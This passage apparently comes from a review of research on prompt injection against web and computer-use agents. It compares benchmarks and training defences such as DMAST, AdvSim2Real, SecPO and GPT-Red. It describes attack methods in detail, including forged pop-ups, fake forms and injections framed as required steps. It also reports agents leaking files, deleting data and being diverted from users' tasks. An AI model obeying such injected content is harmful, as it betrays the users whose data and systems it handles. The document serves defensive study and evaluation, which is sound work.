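Gemini's overall figure for Email, 56.7%, is the average of its rates on the summarising and replying tasks. Email would have been Gemini's safest platform by a wide margin if the test had used only the summarising task, and about as dangerous as the pop-up sites if it had used only the replying task. In the table, Gemini appears 30 points more vulnerable on Messenger than on Email, largely because the Messenger cases always ask for replies. On replying tasks alone, Email has the higher rate by 10 points, or three runs out of 30.

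Summarising is not always safe, though. The same agent attempted 94.7% of the hostile tasks on BBC News, where the user also wanted a summary. There the injection was a pop-up, and the hostile tasks involved filling in a form rather than sending an email. The effect of the user's task therefore seems to depend on the injection's appearance and the action it calls for.

The five platforms would be difficult to use for a grouped split, because a developer who trained an agent on four of them and tested it on Messenger would be holding out the website, the form of the injection and some of the attacker's goals together. To hold out only the website, she would need several chat services with the same user tasks and hostile requests.

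Cao and colleagues also tested the effect of position by moving the injection from the start of the inbox or message list to the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones, so testing only one position could have favoured either model, depending on the position.

### RedTeamCUA: from the web page to the computer

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connects a virtual Ubuntu desktop to copies of OwnCloud (a file store), RocketChat (a workplace chat service) and a forum modelled on Reddit, so that an injection on a web page can lead to damage on the computer. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to find installation instructions on one of these platforms and follow them. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, and the injection presents the hostile action as a required step.

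The benchmark combines nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user's instruction can be vague or detailed and the injection can contain code or ordinary language. This gives 864 cases, all using the same general injection template.

In the main test, the agent starts on the page that contains the injection, so it cannot miss the attack by failing to find that page. Afterwards, a script checks the machine to see whether the attacker's goal was reached. Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once, so their rates are not comparable with VPI-Bench's averages. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against GPT-4o, 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator. Much of Operator's low rate comes from its requests for human confirmation, and with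 a user who approves everything, the rate was 30.9%.

Liao and colleagues report that RocketChat had the highest attack success rate. They suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a forum comment, and that sending data is natural in a chat. The results for separate attacker goals support the second reason more clearly. No agent leaked a file through OwnCloud or the forum, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in about half of the cases. Through RocketChat, it succeeded in 26.7% of cases. When the goal was to delete or alter data, its success rates were almost the same on OwnCloud (60.0%) and RocketChat (60.1%), and Operator's rate was lowest on RocketChat. Most agents attempted more attacks on RocketChat, so greater trust in direct messages may still contribute, but much of the gap in successes reflects how easy it is to send a file from each platform.

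A second test used 50 high-risk cases and made the agents find the page themselves. The attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 50%, and in 15 of the 25 failed attacks the agent never reached the injection. Newer models no longer had this accidental protection. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 38 of 46 completed cases, or 83%. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was also 50%, but this model recognised the injection in all 25 cases where the attack failed.

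The same 50 cases served as an outside benchmark for defences built by other groups. Among the variants of two detection systems, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, the best flagged 30% of the injections. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to put trusted instructions above outside data, followed the injection about half the time. Liao and colleagues had picked these cases because attacks succeeded most often on them, so the defences would probably do better on the full benchmark.

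### WASP and MMA-SafetyBench

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Its 84 cases combine 21 attacker goals with two user tasks per site and two injection templates. Depending on the agent and its set-up, the injections diverted it from the user's task in 16.7% to 85.7% of cases, but it completed the attacker's goal in at most 16.7%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Only the Claude agents worked from screenshots alone. The injections diverted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 58.3% of cases, and it completed the attacker's goal in 6.0%. Twelve of the goals exist only on GitLab and nine only on Reddit, so comparing the two sites would also mean comparing different goals.

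*MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest of the four benchmarks and covers the widest range of settings. It inserts deceptive content, mostly forged system alerts, into recorded sequences of steps from harmless tasks, at a point where the content could affect the next action. The 1,083 sequences cover websites, desktop programs, mobile apps, documents and videos. An attack succeeds if the model outputs a click inside the forged button or, for documents and videos, produces the output the attacker wanted. The benchmark doesn't execute the model's actions, so its attack success rates should be higher than those of benchmarks that require a finished attack.

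The original instructions to the models differed between the five domains, and some encouraged obedience. The desktop instructions, for example, told the model to trust on-screen prompts as necessary steps. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with more neutral instructions. The table gives the average attack success rate across nine models.

| Domain | Sequences | Original instructions | Neutral instructions |
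|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 200 | 43.0% | 37.7% |
| Documents | 200 | 48.9% | 45.3% |
| Mobile apps | 283 | 51.2% | 46.5% |
| Desktop programs | 209 | 63.7% | 59.2% |
| Videos | 191 | 69.2% | 64.3% |

The order of the domains did not change, so the original instructions do not explain it. The neutral instructions warned the models not to give pop-ups and alerts priority over the user's task, which may explain part of the small overall drop.

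Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 was most vulnerable on the desktop, at 75.1%, while Llama-3.2-11B had its lowest rate there, at 14.4%. With neutral instructions, Llama's desktop rate rose to 35.9%, so its apparent resistance depended on the prompt. The samples are also less varied than their size suggests, because the desktop sequences come from only 42 user tasks and the video tasks use only 13 videos.

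A defence can also look strong on one benchmark and useless on another. In MMA-SafetyBench, one added instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity lowered the average attack success rate from 55.2% to 19.5%. In VPI-Bench, a longer and more specific warning lowered the rate for some agents and platforms and raised it for others. In WASP, a warning roughly halved the share of cases in which GPT-4o was diverted, from 32.1% to 16.7%, but hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and the wording of the warnings also differ, so the benchmarks may not fully explain the disagreement. Still, a developer who had tested only on MMA-SafetyBench would have greatly overestimated how well such warnings work.

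### Undisclosed training data

Suppose an agent follows 5% of injections on a travel site and 40% in a chat service. Chat messages may be harder to resist, or the developer may have trained the agent against injections on travel sites but never in chats. In the second case, the travel site is familiar material, and only the chat result tests whether the training transfers. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. Cao and colleagues and Liao and colleagues could describe Anthropic's safeguards only in outline, as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and detection. Evtimov and colleagues add that many benchmarks major developers use before a release are not public either.

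Familiarity can also raise the rate, because an agent that navigates shopping sites well is less likely to get lost while pursuing an attacker's goal. A high rate on Amazon is therefore not evidence that Amazon was absent from training.

The reduction R from the worked example would help because it compares an agent before and after training to resist injections, but developers of closed models usually release only the trained version. Comparing successive releases is a poor substitute. The attack success rate on RedTeamCUA's high-risk cases fell from 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 50% for Opus 4.6, but the later model may have had better general reasoning, more training against injections, or training examples that resembled the benchmark.

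That last possibility becomes more likely once a benchmark is public. Cao and colleagues released their test cases and the code for their websites, and Evtimov and colleagues released the code and data for WASP. A developer could train a later model on this material deliberately, or include it by accident in a general web crawl. Neither has been documented for these four benchmarks. The effect could be large, however, because the injections are so uniform. RedTeamCUA in effect tests one attack style, and WASP two. An agent that learned to recognise RedTeamCUA's single template could resist nearly all 864 cases without becoming any better at resisting other wording.

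Fixed injections can understate the risk even for a model with no previous exposure to the benchmark. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the standard injection in 50 RedTeamCUA cases succeeded 4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and never against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An adaptive attacker with up to ten attempts per case succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

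These benchmarks are more informative when researchers train a defence on data they have described and use the benchmark only for testing, as they did when they tested the WARD detector on VPI-Bench and WASP. They can then check whether the training data contained similar websites, pop-ups or templates. If the underlying model is closed, they still cannot check what it was trained on before that.

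## DMAST and AdvSim2Real: web agents trained against a learning attacker

DMAST (March 2026) and AdvSim2Real (October 2026) each trained an open model to resist injections and tested it on tasks held out of training. Both trained the browser-use agent itself and used no separate detector. DMAST's agent receives a screenshot and the page's text, while AdvSim2Real's receives only the text.

### Attackers that learn during training

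Developers can fine-tune an agent on a fixed collection of injections, but the agent learns less from them as it gets better at resisting them. Mickel Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in safety training for chat models, where attackers specialise in exploits that no longer work and defenders lag behind new threats. Their system, Self-RedTeam, trains attacker and defender together, so each always faces a current opponent. OpenAI's GPT-Red and the WARD detector also come from this kind of co-training.

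*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied co-training to web agents in a method called ARLAS. One language model writes a line of hostile text into the page at every step, while a second, the agent, tries to finish the user's task without revealing the user's private details. The agent trains against all earlier versions of the attacker as well as the latest, because it might otherwise forget how to resist old attacks while learning to resist new ones.

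ARLAS held out tasks from BrowserGym, a collection of web tasks, and presented them as text. On these tasks, the final attacker obtained private data from the untrained agent in 55% of runs and from the trained agent in 37%. Attackers produced by two other training methods succeeded in only 9% and 11% of runs against the untrained agent, and in 6% against the trained one. On AgentDojo, an outside benchmark for agents that use software tools, the rate fell only from 6.3% to 5.4%. The reduction R from the worked example is therefore 0.33 against ARLAS's own attacker and 0.14 on AgentDojo, although a starting rate of 6.3% leaves little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues left visual injections for future work.

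*CoER* (2026) varies the method by keeping earlier versions of the agent as well as the attacker, and *CoDeL* (2026) varies it by using a tree search to find attacks.

### How DMAST trains the agent

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on ARLAS, extended the approach to agents that also take screenshots as input in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST). The attacker receives the clean page and the user's task, then writes styled HTML and chooses where to insert it. The browser renders the altered page, and the system takes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree from it. A fake form therefore appears in the image and as labelled fields in the text, with the same message in both. The attacker's goal is always to make the agent reveal private data, such as a password or card number.

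Before training anything, Liu and colleagues measured how well attacks worked through the page text and through the screenshot. They used Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, as both agent and attacker, and ran 1,000 episodes per condition. The attack succeeded in 24.1% of runs when it altered only the text, 34.4% when it altered only the screenshot, and 35.7% when it altered both. This suggests that images are the greater danger, which matters for computer-use agents that receive only screenshots. However, when only the screenshot was altered, DMAST's agent still had the clean page text, which those agents would not have.

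The training has three stages. In the first, the 27B model plays both roles in 8,000 runs, half of them without an attacker, and the smaller Gemma-3-12B learns to imitate the successful steps of each role.

The second stage starts with steps from successful runs that had no attack. The attacker adds an injection to the page, but the correct action stays the same. A model that sees both the clean and altered pages writes a few sentences of reasoning that lead to the correct action without mentioning the injection. The 12B model learns from these examples to continue the task instead of discussing the attack.

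In the third stage, the 12B model plays both agent and attacker under different prompts and learns by trial and error. If the agent finishes the task and reveals nothing, it scores 1 and the attacker scores −1. If the agent reveals private data, it scores −1 and the attacker scores 1. If the agent fails the task but reveals nothing, both score −1, so the agent gets the same score for refusing to act as for leaking data.

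The agent attempts each task 16 times against the same attacker, and the training method compares the scores within that group. The weight of a run in the update is

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 runs score 1 and twelve score −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so A is 1.73 for each good run and −0.58 for each bad one. Training makes the actions in the good runs more likely and those in the bad runs less likely. If all 16 runs get the same score, A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted this stage to tasks on which both sides had already had some success.

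At the start of the ten rounds of this self-play, the attacker's messages were mostly generic requests for credentials. Later ones sometimes mentioned items from the user's task, which also made pop-ups more effective in the experiments on existing agents. The attacker's wording became more varied, but its strategies barely did. The researchers sorted the attacks into 15 strategies by keyword, and the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly the attacker used them, rose only from 3.21 to 3.27.

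### DMAST on new tasks and new sites

All of DMAST's training tasks come from MiniWob++, a set of small practice pages with one exercise each, such as choosing a date or dragging a name to a new place in a list. Liu and colleagues held out 28 of its 125 tasks for testing. Some tasks closely resemble each other, such as drag-items and drag-items-grid, so a held-out task may be very similar to one used in training.

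The second test uses 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, whose websites are larger and more realistic. The paper calls these tasks out-of-distribution because the agent trained only on MiniWob++. The websites, page layouts and user tasks all change at once, but the attacker is still Gemma-3-27B. It writes the injections in both tests and wrote the attacks for the first two training stages, with the same goal.

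The table compares DMAST with the untrained model and four other defences. SPAG, like DMAST, uses self-play. ART (automatic red teaming) trains the agent by trial and error against a fixed set of attacks. Online fine-tuning trains the agent repeatedly on its own successful runs. The prompt defence only adds security instructions.

| Agent | MiniWob++: attack success | MiniWob++: tasks completed | VisualWebArena: attack success | VisualWebArena: tasks completed |
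|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Prompt defence | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| SPAG | 14.4% | 22.7% | 35.1% | 6.2% |
| ART | 14.6% | 21.8% | 30.9% | 8.2% |
| Online fine-tuning | 15.1% | 18.4% | 33.0% | 7.2% |
| DMAST | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| DMAST with prompt defence | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The reduction R is 0.43 on the held-out MiniWob++ tasks and 0.48 on VisualWebArena, so DMAST's gain was no smaller on new websites than on new tasks from the familiar collection. This is the best evidence from these projects that trained resistance can carry over to new sites. The evidence is incomplete because the result tables cover only unseen tasks. Calculating how much of the original gain was lost in either test would require the rate on the training tasks.

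The drop from 41.2% to 21.4% on VisualWebArena is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DMAST's 9.5-point lead over ART is only about 1.5 standard errors. The reported standard errors on MiniWob++ are smaller, but they are the size expected from roughly 900 independent runs, and those runs come from only 28 tasks. If runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would double, and DMAST's lead over the other trained agents would no longer be clear.

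On VisualWebArena, most of the avoided leaks did not turn into completed tasks. The share of runs with a leak fell by 19.8 percentage points, while the share of completed tasks rose by 4.0, from about six tasks to ten. The share of runs in which the agent failed without leaking anything therefore rose by 15.8 points, to 68.4%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the low completion rate as a limitation and attribute it mainly to the size of the 12B model. A larger model that could navigate these sites might leak less or more. The result is better on MiniWob++, where completed tasks rose by more than leaks fell.

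Both measures come from runs under attack, so they do not show how the trained agent behaves on harmless pages.

The first two stages, which use attacks written in advance, lowered the attack success rate on VisualWebArena from 41.2% to 36.7%, and the third, self-play, lowered it to 21.4%. Self-play therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the gain on new sites, compared with just over half on MiniWob++. This is consistent with the idea that training against a learning attacker generalizes better than training on a fixed set of examples. But in self-play, unlike the earlier stages, the agent also learns from its own mistakes, which could explain the difference too. ART is a closer comparison because its agent learns from its own mistakes against fixed attacks, but its result is too uncertain to show whether the learning attacker matters.

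The prompt defence needs no training, yet it had a lower attack success rate than DMAST on both test sets. Liu and colleagues argue that it makes the agent too cautious, since task completion on VisualWebArena fell from 6.2% to 3.1%. That is a difference of about three tasks, and the prompt did not reduce completion on MiniWob++. Combining the prompt with DMAST gave the lowest attack success rates on both test sets. On VisualWebArena, the combined rate was only one percentage point below that of the prompt alone, so the main benefit of training there may be that the agent completes more tasks.

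### The simulated web of AdvSim2Real

An agent that always solves a task learns nothing more from it, because A is then zero. DMAST's set of tasks stays fixed throughout training, but *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) generates new tasks as the agent improves. To avoid building a website for each task, it uses a world model, a language model called WebWorld-14B. Given the pages so far and the agent's latest action, WebWorld-14B writes the page that would probably appear next, as an accessibility tree. Another model, the judge, reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Neither the world model nor the judge changes during training.

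The first stage contains no injections. One model writes tasks, and the agent, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, attempts each of them several times. If the agent completes a task in a share p of its attempts, the task writer earns

q = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

less a penalty for repetition. A task that the agent completes half the time earns 1, and one that it always or never completes earns nothing.

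An attacker joins in the second stage. It proposes an instruction to display and the step at which to display it, and the world model writes a page that includes the instruction as a notice. An attacker that earned a reward for every failure would also profit from tasks that the agent fails unaided. AdvSim2Real avoids this by first recording several runs without an attack. It replays each one up to the chosen step, adds the injection and lets the agent continue. The attacker earns

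(successful runs that now fail) / (successful runs) − a penalty for repetition,

provided that the notice appears on the page. Suppose the agent completes a task in four of six clean runs and three of the four fail after the injection. The attacker earns ¾ before any penalty, and the two runs that had already failed do not count.

The agent then trains on a mixture of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and tasks without attacks. Each stage has three rounds.

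The test consists of 150 form-filling tasks, such as updating a billing record or choosing the cheapest product that meets several conditions. They differ from the tasks generated in training, but they come from ten templates, and fifty are close variants of eight original tasks. Every form has two fields the agent must leave alone and two buttons it must not press. The attacker may inject once per run and wins by preventing the agent from completing the task, whatever else the agent does, so Hashmi and colleagues report the share of tasks completed rather than an attack success rate.

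### Familiar attackers and Kimi-K3

Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent against the three versions of the attacker saved during training and against Kimi-K3, a leading general-purpose model that was not used in training. The table gives the share of tasks the judge considered complete, averaged over three runs, or two for Kimi-K3.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
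| Untrained 4B model | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After first stage (tasks only) | 79.33% | 54.34% | not tested |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |
| Second stage alone | 76.67% | 57.04% | not tested |
| Untrained 9B model | 78.22% | 56.96% | not tested |

Training improved the agent in all three conditions and did not reduce its ordinary performance. But task completion under attack depends on both how well the agent does the task and how well it ignores the injection. Two thirds of the gain against the familiar attackers, 6.27 of 9.41 points, came in the first stage, before the agent had seen any injections. The untrained 9B model did about as well under attack as the fully trained 4B model, so general ability can produce a similar result.

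Ability does not fully explain the result, because an agent that skipped the first stage also reached 57%, despite a lower rate on clean tasks. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the first stage improves capability and the second improves robustness. But the second stage also includes practice on ordinary tasks, so it does not isolate the effect of the injections.

One way to allow for ability is to calculate the share of clean completions that an attack removes:

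L = 1 − (completion under attack / completion without attack).

L fell over the whole training from 0.36 to 0.29 against the familiar attackers, a relative reduction of 18%, and from 0.69 to 0.62 against the unfamiliar Kimi-K3, a reduction of 10%. On these figures, a little over half of a modest gain carried over to the unfamiliar attacker. The drop caused by Kimi-K3 barely shrank in absolute terms, from 51.9 points to 50.6.

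These estimates are rough. The rise of 7.72 points under Kimi-K3 would be about two standard errors if all runs were independent, but they are not, because the 150 tasks come from ten templates. The repeated runs also test only one trained copy of each agent, so they do not measure how much the result would vary with retraining.

The Kimi-K3 test also did not include the agent from the end of the first stage. That stage alone raised completion by 6.27 points against the familiar attackers, so better task performance might account for most of the 7.72-point gain. Completion under Kimi-K3 was 29.67%, 30.33% and 30.72% after the first, second and third rounds of training with injections, so nearly all of the gain was present after one round. Testing the first-stage agent would show whether the gain came from that round or from the first stage.

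Some of the improvement also came from the agent running out of actions less often. Under Kimi-K3, the untrained agent used all 12 of its actions without giving a final answer in 28.3% of runs, compared with 15.4% for the fully trained one. An agent that gets stuck less often after an interruption is more useful, but this is different from recognising that a notice has no authority.

During the second stage, completion rose by 5.78 points against the first-round attacker, 2.54 against the second-round attacker and 1.11 against the third-round attacker. The agent had trained longest on the oldest attacks, because the training mixture retains them. If the pattern is real, resistance depended partly on exposure to a particular attacker, but differences of this size could also be chance.

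Kimi-K3's attacks differed from those of the familiar attackers in more than strength. Kimi-K3 specified an injection in at least 95% of runs, compared with 66.5% to 81.0% for the familiar attackers. In the simulator, text that Kimi-K3 had specified was visible on the page in 72% to 81% of runs, while the exact text specified by the familiar attackers appeared in fewer than 0.5%. The world model can soften or omit requests it treats as implausible. The familiar attackers still did harm, since completion was 19 to 35 points lower in runs where they specified an injection, but their messages may have reached the agent in a weaker form.

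### From the simulator to a browser

The first-stage agents also attempted the 150 tasks in a real browser, without injections. A fixed program, rather than a model, checked the submitted forms. Completion rose from 25.56% for the untrained agent to 44.44% after the first stage, so the improvement carried over to the browser, but the same two agents had scored 74.89% and 79.33% in the simulator. On two templates that require choosing among products or services, no agent submitted a correct form in the browser, although the judge had accepted 40% to 58% of the simulated attempts.

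Hashmi and colleagues never ran the agents from the second stage in a browser, with or without attacks. Every figure for resistance therefore comes from one model judging pages that another model wrote. An injected notice can cause the simulator to reject a correct form, for example by saying that submission is blocked. In 13.4% of the cases where a run succeeded without an attack and failed with one, the agent took the same actions and only its closing message differed. Such failures do not show that the agent obeyed the attacker. The researchers also did not check that each task was still possible after the injection appeared.

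### Which conditions were new at test

| Condition | ARLAS | DMAST | AdvSim2Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | New tasks within BrowserGym; AgentDojo is a different environment | New in VisualWebArena | Not held out; new form-filling tasks |
| Layout | Not tested separately | New in VisualWebArena, together with the website | Not held out |
| Position | Not held out; random line of the page text | Not held out; attacker chooses | Not held out; attacker chooses |
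| Attack style | Not held out separately; AgentDojo brings its own attacks | Not held out | Not held out separately |
| Attacker | New: attackers from rival methods, and AgentDojo | Same model that wrote the early training attacks | New: Kimi-K3 |

Adding an unseen attacker to the four conditions is useful because it tests whether the agent has only learned to resist the attacker it trained against. It is a weaker test than a held-out style, because Kimi-K3 received the same instructions as the familiar attackers and could have used the same kinds of persuasion in different words. Kimi-K3 is also only partly adaptive, because it reacts to the current page and the action the agent is about to take but does not learn from earlier runs which messages work on this agent.

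Co-training makes it harder to hold out an attack style, because an attacker that invents its own messages may produce some in that style. A developer who wanted to reserve claims of authority for the test would have to screen every message generated in training and discard those that make such claims. DMAST's keyword labels could serve as a crude filter, but they could miss claims phrased in unexpected words.

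Holding out a layout is simpler but takes a lot of compute. AdvSim2Real could exclude one of its ten templates from training, test on it, and repeat this for the others. Hashmi and colleagues recorded 41.5 GPU-hours for one round of the first stage. At that rate, the three first-stage rounds would take about 1,250 GPU-hours over ten repetitions, before any training against injections.

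## SecPO and GPT-Red: whether resistance learned on text carries over to screens

Generating hostile text takes far less compute than rendering web pages and running an agent through them. Developers could save compute by training against injections in text if the resistance carries over to screenshots. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *SecPO*. They trained the model itself, with no separate detector, on injected text alone and then attacked it through images of documents.

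### How SecPO trains on text

SecPO builds on Meta SecAlign, an earlier training method and one of the defences that Liao and colleagues tried on RedTeamCUA. Both methods give the model two labelled inputs, the user's instruction and untrusted data such as an email. To make a training example, the developers take an ordinary instruction with its accompanying text and add an instruction from another example at the beginning or end of that text. The right response is the one the model gives, before this training, when the added instruction is absent, and the wrong response is the one it gives to the added instruction.

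Training raises the probability of the right response relative to the wrong one. Let D be the log-probability of the right response minus that of the wrong one, for the model in training when it reads the injected text. The weight of an example in the update is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(β(D − D₀))),

where β is 0.1 and D₀ is the same difference for the untrained model. Meta SecAlign calculates D₀ on the injected text, where the untrained model tends towards the wrong response. SecPO calculates it on the clean text, where the untrained model strongly prefers the right one.

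Suppose D₀ is −20 on the injected text and 40 on the clean text, and training has raised D to 30. The weight is then 0.7% under Meta SecAlign and 73% under SecPO. Under Meta SecAlign, the model has almost stopped learning from this example because it is already much safer than it was at the start. SecPO instead compares D with the starting model's value on the clean text, which is still higher, so the model continues to learn from the example.

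SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, an automated attacker makes up to 240 attempts against the current model, which then trains on the most effective injection. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small text model, then reused the resulting 19,157 examples to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model that also accepts images.

### From text to document images

For the image test, Chen and colleagues used an adaptive attack from *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). Two researchers worked on both papers. The user asks a real question about a document, such as the value of a field in a form. The attacker can change only the image, and adds one line of text at the top. The attacker's three goals are to extract private information, to trigger a harmful tool call in a simulated setting, and to trigger one in OpenClaw, an existing agent program.

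The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B. In the adaptive tests, a case counts as a success if any of the attempts works.

| Test | Attempts | Untrained | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: instruction-following tasks | 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Text: AgentDojo | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Text: DTaP, 1,838 agent tasks | fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
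| Image: private information | 1,600 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Image: tool call | 1,600 | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Image: OpenClaw | 1,600 | 80% | 92% | 0% |

On harmless document images, the SecPO model answered 95.2% of questions correctly, compared with 96.0% for the untrained model, so it was still able and willing to read images. The reduction R from the worked example is between 0.85 and 0.89 on the three text tests and 1 on all three image goals.

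Chen and colleagues call the image result surprising and offer little explanation beyond noting that security learned from text can transfer. Training on text is not enough by itself, because Meta SecAlign was also trained on text and failed against the images. Meta SecAlign also failed against adaptive text attacks, so SecPO most likely produced a more general resistance to adaptive attacks, which then also worked on images. The image test did not include a model with only one of SecPO's two changes, so it is unclear which was responsible. On the instruction-following tasks, both mattered. Stronger training attacks lowered the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new reference value lowered it further to 13.3%.

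One possible mechanism is that the model learned to treat everything labelled as data as material to read, whatever its form. This would be hard to apply to a computer-use agent, because even if a developer labelled the whole screenshot as untrusted, the agent would still have to act on some of its contents, such as legitimate instructions on a form. SecPO assumes that the agent receives explicit labels, and it trains the model to disregard injected content. Chen and colleagues treat it as a separate, open problem to make a model follow instructions in the data only when they fit the user's request. Their model can still act on harmless information. It completed 71.7% of tasks on AgentDyn, which requires agents to change their plans in response to what they find, and the untrained model completed the same share. However, AgentDyn supplies that information as text.

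Of the four conditions, only layout clearly changed, because a page image replaced plain text. The images were documents, so they did not test new websites. The position was familiar, because the line at the top of the image corresponds to the start of the text, one of the two places used in training. Attack style was not held out either, because the training attacks already included claims of authority, urgency and role play, although a different search procedure produced the test attacks. The biggest change was in the channel, from text to pixels, which is separate from all four conditions.

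The test also used only one family of attacks. A document has no competing buttons or notices, and the model had to answer a question about it rather than choose where to click. The attacker's goal was unrelated to the user's question, which may have made the injections easier to resist. Chen and colleagues found that many of the text attacks that still worked on SecPO presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, which is close to what made pop-ups effective in the earlier experiments. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task. The 0% may therefore not hold for a notice that appears to be part of the user's workflow.

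### The same words as text and as an image

SecPO's lower rate on images could partly reflect a difference in how models treat text and images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) compared the two by giving models the same content in each form. They were testing Pictionary, a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it and requires no training of either the agent or a detector.

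In a first experiment, which involved no attacks, six models received two contradictory instructions, one as text and one in an image. For example, one was to write a sentence about a cat and the other to write one about a dog. The models followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the image instruction, although they nearly always followed either one when it appeared alone. They could evidently read the image but gave its instruction less weight.

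The researchers then pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts, who worked 144 hours in total. They tried every attack on banking tasks from AgentDojo in both forms. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | Content as text | Content as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
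| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

The image form helped every model, but by very different amounts. The benefit was small for the two models that already resisted most text attacks and almost absent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to developers teaching models to follow instructions mostly through text. During training, images tend to be things to describe or answer questions about. Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, they compared models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, that training raised the attack success rate from 2.4% to 69.0% for text but only from 0% to 4.8% for images. In the second, they fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions presented as images. The success rate of image attacks rose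 by 13 to 19 percentage points, even though the training data contained no injections.

The gap cannot by itself explain SecPO's result, because the image attack succeeded in at least 80% of cases against the untrained Qwen3.6-27B. But it may have made the attack easier for the trained model to resist. Developers train computer-use agents to act on what a screen shows, and Zhang and colleagues expect such training to narrow the gap. SecPO was not tested on a model after that kind of training. An agent that has learned to follow prompts in dialogue boxes may therefore retain less of the resistance it learned on text.

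The order of the two channels can also reverse, as it did in DMAST's attacks on an untrained web agent. DMAST's attacker designed page elements such as fake forms, while Pictionary renders plain black text on a white background. Looking like a form may restore some of the authority that an instruction loses as plain text in an image. This is a guess, because the models and tasks also differed. Either way, results from document images are weak evidence about images of an interface.

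### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI included screenshots in the training itself. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that learned by competing against many models at once. OpenAI used about as much compute on the attacker as on the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so here too the agent's own model received the training.

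In each training environment, the agent does an ordinary task and the attacker can alter one piece of outside content. Most environments present that content as text, including web pages, emails, calendar entries, files and the output of software tools, but two kinds use images. In the computer-use environments, the agent works from screenshots and the attacker controls a region chosen beforehand, such as a banner advertisement or a user comment. In the other kind, a search or document tool returns an image that the attacker has replaced or added. The agent earns its reward by ignoring the injection and completing the user's task.

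A smaller experiment from the same project bears on a question that DMAST left open, whether training against a learning attacker makes an agent more robust than training against a fixed one. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three attackers: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and a model that learned during training. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests. These tests were text conversations in which the attacker used a lower-priority message to try to override a higher-priority one, so the result does not settle the question for screens. The researchers also found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow range of strategies, and that training it against several defenders made its attacks more varied.

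For GPT-5.6, OpenAI held out several things:

- **Stronger attacks.** The model trained on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and the test used the more successful half.
- **Datasets.** In each broad area, such as web search or calls to software tools, OpenAI kept one dataset out of training.
- **A whole domain.** Training contained no attacks on agents that write and run code.
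- **Human attacks.** The test included attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition.

In the first three tests, GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in more than 50% and up to 89% of cases. Wallace and colleagues note that errors in the labels and scoring can keep any model below 100%. After correcting a scoring error, the researchers found that none of the human attacks had succeeded. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios modelled on that competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

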